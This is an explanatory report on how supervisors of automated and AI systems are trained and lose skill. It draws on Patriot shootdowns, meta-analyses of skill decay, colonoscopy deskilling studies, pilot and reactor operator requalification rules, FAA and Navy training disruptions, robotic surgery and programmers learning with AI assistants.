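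In *The Human Side of Automation*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) wrote that air defence organisations lacked a good understanding of what a supervisor's job consists of and how to train people for it. They argued that the Army should select and train supervisors differently from traditional operators because the jobs differ.

A lack of vigilance doesn't explain the second shootdown very well. The officer was alert and giving orders, but he needed to know, and to remember under pressure, how two settings worked in combination. The general in charge of air defence training at the time described the job fairly, but treated the problem as one of vigilance, when he asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom".

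A short drill could have taught him that. An instructor would have shown a crew a false track while the system was in automatic mode and the launchers were on standby, then let them see what the order did. But the arrangement was new, so no course back home could have included it. The commanders who introduced it would have had to run the drill themselves within a few days, during the war.

More general preparation might have helped the crews with both shootdowns. The near misses of 1991 had already shown that Patriot could misidentify aircraft, so instructors had 12 years to turn them into exercises. Two of the system's 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in 2003 hit friendly aircraft. That is a high failure rate, but engagements were so rare that most operators had little chance to see one go wrong before the war.

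The automatic mode gave even well-trained operators few chances to influence an engagement, so training wasn't the only problem. Hawley had spent years arguing against the way the Army used the system, so his account naturally supports his earlier warnings. Still, the officer misunderstood how the system worked, and the Army could have corrected that with very little effort.

### Showing people where an AI system fails

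People who supervise AI systems seem to want the kind of information that the Patriot crews lacked. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) asked 21 pathologists what they needed to know before using an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted explanations of individual results, but also an introduction to the tool's known strengths and limits and what its developers had designed it to do.

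In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) heard similar accounts from computer scientists and psychologists who supervised an AI system that graded tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the AI's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or, when they understood the AI's weaknesses, to look for unjustified points.

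These studies show what people ask for, but neither tested whether providing it makes them better supervisors. A written list of weaknesses might do little more than the warnings that failed in Berlin. It could also work better, because trainees could learn from it where to look, while the warnings covered only the possibility that the aid might fail. Trainees would then have fewer cases to check and a reason to check them.

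Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They used an algorithm to find groups of similar cases in which people had relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in a rule about when to trust the AI. In a short onboarding course, people learned these rules, with examples, before they worked with the AI on tasks such as spotting traffic lights in photographs. The researchers report that this can make people and AI more accurate together.

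The method deals with one of the main difficulties in building a course, because the algorithm looks for patterns that nobody has noticed yet. It still needs cases with known answers, which are easy to get for traffic lights but harder for a medical scan if the patient never returns. People were also tested on brief tasks soon after the lesson, so it is unclear whether they would still apply the rules months later, after hundreds of correct outputs.

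AI errors also tend to cluster, so the waiting times at the start of this section are too simple. A trainee at an insurer might see no errors for months and then 30 in a week, all because the system misreads a new claim form. She would get plenty of practice at spotting that problem, but the Berlin experiments suggest that this might not help her much with the next one.

Perturbation training, a method used with teams of people, may help supervisors learn to catch rare failures. Instructors deliberately disrupt a task so that the team has to adapt. The National Academies committee on human-AI teams notes that this has sometimes worked better than teaching team members each other's jobs. But the committee also says it is an open question when people who work with AI need such varied experience and when they should practise a standard procedure until they can do it reliably.

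## How fast does a supervisor's skill fade without practice?

A supervisor who practised rare failures in training may not face one for years, and by then she will have forgotten some of what she learned. On average, people lose about half the accuracy they gained in training after six or seven months without using a skill, and about half the speed after a year. Those averages come from people who stopped doing a task altogether, whereas most supervisors keep working while the automation does the task for them. Studies disagree about how much skill these supervisors lose.

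### Two ways to get out of practice

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill over a period without practice. A reactor operator on a year's sick leave gets no practice. An airline pilot can also lack practice while working full time, if she flies every week on autopilot and rarely steers the aircraft herself.

The pilot may keep more of her skill, because she still sees the instruments and her airline expects her to check what the automation does. But her employer is less likely to notice if her skill fades. The plant can see from its roster that the operator has been away, so it can retrain her before she returns. The pilot's logbook records hundreds of recent flying hours, but not how well she would cope if the automation failed.

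### After a complete break

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled results from 53 articles. The typical study tested people at the end of training and again after a gap. The measure of loss is the change in the average score, divided by how much scores vary between people:

d = (average after the gap − average after training) / standard deviation

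If d is −1, the average person now scores below about 84% of people who have just finished training.

| Time without practice | Results pooled | d |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

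These figures show more forgetting after a week than after two months. Time alone can't explain that, so the rows must differ in other ways, such as the tasks people had learned. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and 88% come from laboratory studies. The analysis shows that the losses are large, but it's a poor guide to how they build up over time.

Cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, showed a larger loss of skill than physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75). Accuracy fell much more than speed (−1.00 against −0.32). Both findings are worrying for supervisors, because diagnosing a fault is a cognitive task that they have to get right. A supervisor returning from a long break might also work nearly as fast as before and not realise that she is making more mistakes.

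A newer analysis of 457 reports, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimated that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. The dissertation behind that analysis, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), estimated that the whole gain was gone after one to two and a half years.

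The two analyses differ sharply on how much skill is lost in the first few weeks. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of a full standard deviation within a week, which would take about a year at Tatel's rate of 0.08 a month. One likely reason is that Tatel counted only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube, and excluded tests of what people could recite or recognise. Tatel's analysis is newer and has more data and longer gaps, but its tasks are less like working out why a reactor's temperature is rising. A supervisor's diagnostic skill could therefore fade faster than Tatel's averages.

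Retention of individual skills also varies widely around those averages. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certifying. But Boet and colleagues (2011) found that anaesthetists retained an emergency airway procedure for at least a year after one simulation session.

Part of the difference may come from how well people first learn a skill. Overlearning means continuing to practise after getting a task right. In one experiment that Arthur and colleagues describe, people who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun forgot less. Earlier reviewers considered overlearning the most important protection against decay, but only 30 of the pooled results reported how much people had overlearned, so the 1998 analysis couldn't test this properly.

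### Airline pilots without their automation

In an older experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising faults.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in working pilots. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. An experienced copilot carried out their instructions but gave no advice.

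The pilots' hand-flying skills remained reasonably good. Flying by hand as they approached the airport area, they went off course on 1 of 96 route assignments and strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 18 of 96 and more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude on 10 of 96. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0, 4 and 1 out of 48. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

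They had more trouble when they had to navigate by ground radio beacons instead of the flight computer.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Locating the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

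Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without an error. Nearly all of them could operate the beacon equipment, so their main difficulty was keeping track of where they were and what came next.

The experimenters also introduced three instrument faults, with the automatic warnings switched off. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many had difficulty diagnosing the fault or responding to it. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude, although another altimeter in the cockpit was working. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

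Eleven of the pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none ever practised navigating by beacons alone. Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because the pilots' hand control held up without the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to steer, even though only two of them sometimes practised without it.

Casner and colleagues suspected that the pilots who lost their skills were those who had stopped following what the automation did. They asked each pilot about every two minutes whether he or she was thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). This fits their suspicion, but easily distracted pilots might make more errors even if they hadn't lost any skill.

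The study's main limitation is that nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, so some of them may never have been good at the tasks they struggle with now. The study also included only 16 pilots. Still, the results show the same split between hand control and thinking tasks as the older experiment, which did measure its pilots before and after.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

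The best-known evidence that AI erodes a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared doctors' unaided performance before and after they began using this software.

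Four centres in Poland introduced the software in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 unaided ones from the three months after it. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, while doctors got used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

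Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The other results were less clear. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that could be due to chance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed. If the doctors were missing more growths, most of them were probably less dangerous ones.

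The before-and-after study had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI throughout, so it can't rule out other changes during the same winter as the cause of the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The rate still fell after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they couldn't fully check whether the two groups were comparable.

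The doctors also probably hadn't forgotten how to find adenomas, since they had decades of experience and were still getting plenty of unaided practice. It seems more likely that they had got into the habit of waiting for the software's marks instead of searching the whole picture. Critics of the study pointed to an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes travelled less far across the image when AI was on.

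van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offered a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. When software takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. That is sensible advice, but none of the outcomes the Polish study reported got significantly better, so it gives no evidence that the doctors had put their attention to better use.

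In the same correspondence, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needs rigorous trials. They also warned that a loss of unaided skill could make AI look more useful than it is. Randomised trials have found that AI raises the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. If the unaided detection rate of the doctors in those trials had fallen by 6 points, that loss would account for most of the measured benefit.

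### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
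|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may have been temporary. The Polish study tested doctors while they were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian study tested doctors after they no longer had it. Mori worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival research groups.

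The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had gained well over a year's experience by the final phase, and the resulting improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection held steady after AI arrived, and that the doctors who were best at it improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this result a reassuring signal. But doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the wider evidence that relying on AI can harm doctors' performance and concluded that this evidence doesn't establish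 how large or lasting the harm is.

A temporary change of habit would explain the Polish and Norwegian results. It fits Okumura's results less well, because those doctors also worked both with and without AI. To test this explanation, a trial would have to give AI to some doctors and not others, then test both groups without it at regular intervals. These studies all involved doctors who were already qualified or well into their training. Beginners who learn with AI from the start might never acquire the skill.

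### Recency rules and requalification

Under a recency rule, people stay qualified only if they have done the job within a set recent period. Requalification is periodic retraining and testing of qualified people. US reactor operators and airline pilots are subject to both.

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Recent work | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter | Three take-offs and landings every 90 days |
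| Simulator | Operating test every year | Training or a check every 6 months for captains and every 12 for first officers |
| Longer cycle | Requalification programme with a written exam every 24 months | Full proficiency check every 12 months for captains |

Section 55.53 of the NRC's regulations sets the shift requirement, and sections 121.439 and 121.441 of the FAA's set the requirements for pilots. Airlines in the Advanced Qualification Program can follow their own approved schedule instead. According to the NRC, plant owners write and run the requalification tests for reactor operators, and the agency inspects each programme every other year. A reactor operator's licence lasts six years, and operators can renew it by showing that they have kept up their experience, health and requalification.

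The 2025 averages offer a rough comparison. If people lose skill at a steady rate, they would lose this much of what they gained in training:

| Time without practice | Accuracy gain lost | Speed gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 23% | 12% |
| 6 months | 46% | 23% |
| 12 months | 92% | 46% |
| 24 months | All | 92% |

On these figures, 90 days is a reasonable interval, but a year is too long for any skill that requires accuracy and goes unused in between. Licensed operators probably lose skill more slowly than most people in the studies, since they train far longer. Many US plants also send each crew for training every five or six weeks, much more often than the 24-month cycle might suggest.

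The recency rules don't require practice in the skills that fade fastest. The landings required of pilots largely exercise hand control, which held up best in both pilot studies. A reactor operator can meet the quarterly minimum with 56 hours of watching a plant run smoothly. People who have been away from work fall short of these rules, but someone who is at work every day can meet them while the automation does the difficult part. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study were all flying for airlines, yet most couldn't navigate reliably without the flight computer.

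Simulator sessions have to fill that gap, and the important measure is how often each kind of failure comes up in them. Suppose a plant wants its crews to know 60 kinds of failure, and each crew practises four of them in each of nine training weeks a year (all invented numbers). A crew would train about every six weeks but take 20 months to get through the list, so it could go that long without practising a particular failure.

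The rules for private pilots match the evidence more closely. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months and still fly on instruments, which takes more thought. They attribute this difference to research by Mengelkoch and colleagues, though that research found a significant loss of skill after only four months.

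### How quickly skill comes back

People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call the difference "savings". In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later timed himself relearning them. After a month, he needed about a fifth less time than at first. Supervisors should save more time than that, because their knowledge has meaning and structure, but there seems to be no comparable measurement for them.

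Regulators have had to set a number anyway. Under section 55.53, a reactor operator who misses the quarterly minimum must work 40 hours under a qualified operator's direction before returning to duty alone. The original course takes 18 to 24 months, but the 40 hours only have to make up for missed shifts, because the operator must also be up to date with requalification training.

If the experienced doctors in the Norwegian study lost a little of their unaided skill while they used AI, they probably regained it quickly. They did an average of about 170 colonoscopies each after the AI was removed, and their overall detection rate hardly differed from before. But the study didn't test them immediately after the AI was removed, so they may not have lost any skill.

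Tatel cites evidence that simple refresher exercises often fail to restore soldiers' knowledge of procedures such as operating a tank's missile launcher. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the three faults no better than pilots who hadn't. They suspected that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

Even fast relearning may not help in an emergency, because the supervisor has only one attempt. Tatel warns that retention studies can confuse what people remember with what they relearn during the test. An employer can make the same mistake by letting a returning supervisor warm up on the simulator and then recording her best score. Her first attempt, without a warm-up, better indicates how she would handle a real failure.

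## What happens when training is interrupted or pushed aside by other work?

Trainees whose training stops never learn the job, unlike qualified supervisors, who forget part of it when they stop practising. Employers tend to notice the effects late. When training stops outright, the shortage of qualified people appears two or more years later. If other work takes away trainees, instructors or chances to practise, people may still qualify on schedule, but with less skill than their predecessors had.

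### The shutdown and the pandemic

When funding for much of the US government lapsed for 35 days from December 21, 2018, the FAA stopped hiring and training air traffic controllers. According to GAO, the FAA missed its hiring target for fiscal year 2019 by about 400 people as a result, and trainees fell behind.

The shutdown may not explain all 400. It lasted about a tenth of a year, whereas 400 is a third of the roughly 1,200 people the FAA has hired in an average year since 2010. A stop can reduce hiring by more than its length suggests, for instance if applicants take other jobs while they wait. But the FAA had already planned to hire fewer people that year because its workforce had grown in 2018, so it may also have felt less pressure to catch up.

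The pandemic caused a longer interruption. The academy closed for four months in 2020, and GAO's *While Thousands Applied to Become Air Traffic Controllers, There's Still a Shortage* (2026) reports that it ran at reduced capacity for nearly two years after reopening. Facilities kept as few people in the building as possible so that an outbreak wouldn't close them. This kept air traffic moving, but on-the-job training needs an instructor and a trainee side by side, so it slowed or stopped at many facilities.

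| Period | What happened | Effect on hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | Budget cuts and a hiring freeze | About 1,200 fewer hires than planned |
| 2018 to 2019 | 35-day shutdown | About 400 fewer |
| 2020 to 2022 | Academy closed, then ran at reduced capacity | About 400 fewer in fiscal year 2021 alone |
| October to November 2025 | 43-day funding lapse | Hiring and training continued |

The 2025 lapse was the longer of the two shutdowns, yet FAA officials told GAO that training continued throughout. The agency classified controller hiring and on-the-job training as work that could continue without new funding, and it had enough money left from earlier years to keep the academy open. So a funding gap doesn't have to stop training if the employer prepares for it. However, more controllers reportedly missed work during the lapse, which may have left trainees with fewer instructors. Most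 of those trainees are still in training, so it is too early to tell whether they will certify late.

### How a short stop becomes a long shortage

A training school can only make up for lost time if it has spare capacity:

time to clear the backlog = people waiting / (yearly capacity − normal yearly intake)

According to the National Academies, the FAA academy can train about 1,800 students a year. If 1,200 normally arrive each year, a four-month closure would leave 400 waiting. The academy could then run at full capacity, taking 600 more students a year than usual, and clear the backlog in eight months.

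But suppose the academy reopens at half capacity (a hypothetical figure) and trains 900 students a year for two years. The backlog grows by 300 a year to 1,000, and the academy needs another 20 months at full capacity to clear it. By then, four years have passed since the academy closed, and the last people in the queue still need two or three years of training at a facility. If the employer meanwhile raises its normal intake to 1,800 a year, the academy has no spare capacity and never clears the backlog.

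The FAA mostly avoided a queue by hiring fewer people, which left a gap in its workforce instead. If the 400 missing hires of 2019 had succeeded at the same rate as that year's actual hires, about 240 would have certified. They would have done so, on average, in about 2022, or 2023 at the en route centres, when air traffic was recovering from the pandemic.

The FAA fell short of its hiring targets by a total of about 800 people in 2019 and 2021. If it had hired them and six in ten had succeeded, it would have nearly 500 more controllers today. Its workforce shrank by 843 between 2015 and 2025, so the two shortfalls could account for more than half of the decline. This is a rough estimate, because the FAA might have hired fewer people in later years if it had met those targets. It also lost 330 more controllers to attrition than it expected between 2019 and 2024.

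A shortage of controllers also slows the training of their replacements. Nearly all the academy's instructors are former controllers who have reached 56, when controllers must stop directing traffic. The academy let some of them go during the pandemic and now has trouble finding enough, partly because the work is in Oklahoma City and often part-time. Retired controllers can also teach in classrooms and simulators at a facility, but only controllers who currently work there can instruct on live traffic. Each controller the FAA didn't hire in 2019 therefore leaves one fewer potential instructor for the 2,026 people it hired in fiscal year 2025.

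### Trainees who fill in for missing staff

A busy facility can use its trainees as staff even when training hasn't formally stopped. On-the-job training occupies two people at one position. If the facility assigns the trainee to a position he has already qualified for and the instructor to another, they cover two positions.

This saves the facility less than it seems to. If Ana, the invented trainee from the first section, got only 5 hours of instruction a week throughout, she would need 80 weeks instead of 30. The facility would still have to provide 400 instructor hours, and it would wait 50 weeks longer for a fully certified controller. A manager who is short-staffed this week may still delay her training, then face the same choice next week.

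The National Academies describe this practice but found no general link between low staffing and longer training. Trainees have a reason to dislike the practice, because their pay rises as they certify on more positions.

The FAA and the controllers' union started a programme in 2019 that sets expected weekly training hours, but it lapsed during the pandemic. Since the programme resumed, the FAA has tracked each trainee's progress, and senior officials from both organisations have intervened at several facilities and moved out managers who didn't give training enough priority. The National Academies considered it too early to say whether this had shortened training.

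### The Navy's computer course

The US Navy deliberately pushed aside training for its surface warfare officers, who direct the crews that steer and run its ships. Before 2003, new officers spent six months at a school in Newport, Rhode Island, and then joined their first ship. Critics considered the school a waste of time, according to Macaluso's (2011) thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School.

In January 2003, the Navy began sending new officers straight to sea, where they studied computer lessons and learned on the job. They went to Newport for three weeks after qualifying as officer of the deck, the person in charge of the ship's movements during a watch. A Navy news story, *Navy Re-Engineers Surface Warfare Training* (2003), called this "apprenticeship-style training". The Navy told GAO that the change saved about $50 million a year.

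Bowman, Crawford and Mehay (2009) report in *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of Computer-based Training* that the time officers took to qualify fully also fell, from about 24 months to 16. But the 24 months had included six at school, so time on the ship fell by only about two months. Officers now had to fit the lessons into their time on the ship while also leading a division of sailors.

Many of the officers Bowman and colleagues interviewed were unhappy with the arrangement. They found the lessons dull and were embarrassed to run a division before they knew how. The plan also relied on experienced officers to mentor them, and the mentoring was much better on some ships than on others. Officers were more satisfied where the captain held weekly teaching sessions.

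The researchers also analysed a test that 733 officers took at the start of the three-week course. Officers from cruisers, destroyers and frigates were less likely to pass than those from other ships, and officers based on the Atlantic coast did worse than those based elsewhere. Everyone had the same lessons, so the ships probably gave them different amounts of time or help. But the Navy doesn't assign officers to ships at random, and results also varied with the officers' colleges and degree subjects. Most of the gaps had closed by the end of the course, which suggests that a short classroom course can make up for uneven learning on the job, at least for knowledge that a test can measure.

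All these officers had trained under the new system, so the study can't show that the old school produced better ones. The Navy couldn't show whether it did. GAO found in 2010 that the Navy had counted the money and time it saved but hadn't measured how well officers did their jobs afterwards. The Navy accepted GAO's recommendation to measure this, but GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2019) reports that it never did.

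After complaints from the fleet, the Navy brought back a month of introductory teaching. From late 2010, it again provided classroom and simulator training before the first sea posting. CIMSEC's *Circles in Surface Warfare Training*, an essay on a naval discussion site, calls the closure of the old school a misstep and dates the present basic and advanced courses to 2012. The basic course lasts nine weeks, about a third as long as the old school's course.

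### Officers' ship-handling after the 2017 collisions

In 2017, the US Navy had four serious accidents at sea, including two collisions that killed a total of 17 sailors. One of those collisions involved the USS John S. McCain. The Navy's own reviews listed weaknesses in officers' training and experience among the contributing factors.

From January to March 2018, the Navy tested 164 officers who had recently qualified as officer of the deck. Three inspectors from outside the officer's chain of command judged each test.

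| Result | Officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant problems | 29 | 18% |
| Some concerns | 108 | 66% |
| Neither | 27 | 16% |

Officials at the Navy's training command said that the 29 probably shouldn't have been qualified because, among other problems, they had broken basic rules of ship-driving. All 164 had qualified years after the computer course ended, so the course can't have caused their results.

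A better explanation is that qualifying didn't guarantee much practice. Each ship's commanding officer decided when someone was ready, without a common standard of skill. Officers on ships under repair had few chances to stand watch at sea but still qualified. In one of GAO's 24 discussion groups, officers said they had qualified without ever standing a watch at sea. In 17 of the groups, officers said some of their colleagues got more practice than others before qualifying. The groups came from 12 ships that happened to be available, so they don't represent the whole fleet.

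According to Military Times (2021), the Navy commissions nearly twice as many surface warfare officers each year as it needs for junior posts on ships. These officers compete for time driving the ship, so each gets less practice.

After the collisions, the Navy added ship-driving courses and planned to triple the required hours of classroom and simulator training in an officer's first years:

| Course | Before the 2017 collisions | 2019 | Planned for 2021 |
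|---|---|---|---|
| Basic course | 113 | 126 | 126 |
| New course before the first ship | None | 158 | 241 |
| New course after the first ship | None | None | 102 |
| Advanced course | 61 | 77 | 66 |
| Total hours | 174 | 361 | 535 |

The Navy expected to spend about $467 million on the new courses and simulator centres through fiscal year 2025. That is about $58 million a year over the eight years from 2018, which, before adjusting for inflation, is slightly more than the Navy had saved each year by closing the old school.

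The Navy also made some tests stricter. Candidates for command could previously retake a ship-handling test until they passed, but in 2018 the Navy limited them to three attempts, and 5 of the 256 officers it tested could not advance to command. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) reports that the Navy also extended officers' tours of duty, and that most officers believed specialised careers would prepare them better than the current generalist path.

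Some early evidence suggested that focused teaching works. The Navy gave the same ship-handling test to 18 students who had completed a trial version of the new course but had never served at sea. In some cases they outperformed qualified officers with more than a year at sea. That fits the previous findings on experience, since a year on a ship may include very little time driving it. But the group was small, and the Navy was assessing its own course.

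In 2019, the Navy tested another 38 officers and found them no better than the officers it tested in 2018. The 2019 group had taken the basic course before the Navy changed it, so their results aren't evidence against the reforms. Senior officials told GAO that it could take 16 years or more to find out whether the reforms produce better commanding officers, because today's beginners need that long to reach command. GAO wanted the Navy to keep testing newly qualified officers in the meantime.

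Enlisted sailors described a similar problem in a later GAO report, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). They said their courses hadn't prepared them to trace faults in equipment, and they asked for practice on working systems. GAO again recommended that the Navy review how it divides training between the classroom and the ship.

### Surgical trainees and the robot

Surgical trainees lost practice without anyone deciding to cut their training. In open surgery, the surgeon needs extra hands, so a trainee helps from early on and gradually takes over more of the operation. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console through robotic arms, which lets one surgeon do work that used to need two people.

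Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with machines, saw this change in American teaching hospitals. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he spent two years comparing robotic with open surgery at five sites. He then interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals, comparing trainees whom senior surgeons considered high-performing with average ones. He observed 94 operations totaling 478 hours, according to his article *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022).

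Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery. At that rate, a trainee who would have operated for 200 hours in open surgery (an invented figure) gets 10 to 20 hours at the robot. The practice was also worse because, as he explains in The Conversation, senior surgeons constantly corrected trainees in public and often took the controls away. A trainee without the controls can only watch, whereas one who loses the lead in open surgery can still help.

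Few trainees in robotic surgery became competent, and those who did had to bend the rules. *Operating in the shadows*, Beane's doctoral thesis, describes how they specialised earlier than they were supposed to, rehearsed away from patients and struggled through operations with too little supervision. Beane argues that these habits helped the trainees but had harmful side effects for the profession.

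The others also finished their training, and all of them could legally perform robotic surgery. A hospital that checked only who had completed the programme would have missed the loss of skill.

Beane's work is strong evidence of how trainees lost practice, because he watched it happen for hundreds of hours. It is weaker evidence of how much skill they lost, since he relied largely on observation and on surgeons' opinions of the trainees. Hospitals may also have improved their teaching since then, as robotic surgery has become more common.

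### Programmers learning with AI help

Researchers can test this more directly in software, by giving an AI assistant to some learners and not to others. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study conducted through a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. All used the programming language Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once.

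Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the Trio library, using written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant that could write the full, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding how the library works.

The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 100 trials. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

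The widest gap was in questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think that working through those errors taught people how the library behaves. Programmers who had the AI do some of the work had fewer errors to learn from, much as operators of a reliable automated plant have few faults to practise on.

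How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. From the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
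| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able. Telling everyone to ask for explanations might therefore not raise their scores to 69%.

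The trial also lasted only about an hour, the quiz came straight after the tasks, and participants received the same fee however much they learned. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, though more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the problem doesn't seem limited to beginners.

The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already old when the paper appeared, and people had to type requests to it. Newer coding agents can carry out a whole task with much less human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from working with these agents, but they didn't test this.

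Keeping people from using AI during practice was also difficult. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did. In the next pilot, about 25% still used it despite explicit warnings. An employer that wants trainees to practise without AI may therefore have to check that they do.

Other recent studies have found similar results, but the cause is again uncertain. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, though people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask. People also asked for help more often when it cost them less.

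*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had also qualified for elite contests. Perhaps the elite users used AI to help them practise, while the others had it solve the problems for them. Two programmers could produce equally good work with AI but differ greatly in what they had learned.

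*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that none of this proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Controlled experiments can measure learning but involve few people for a short time. Companies' records of AI use cover far more people but don't show what those people have learned.

### Do trainees still need the old skills?

People who welcome these changes can reply that every new tool makes some skills obsolete, and that trainees should spend their time on the skills they will need. A programmer who can ask an AI for a command doesn't have to memorise it. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, found that working with AI changed much of what they did and felt. Its results suggest that they trust AI-written code more than code written by people, and that even reading code is becoming less relevant to them.

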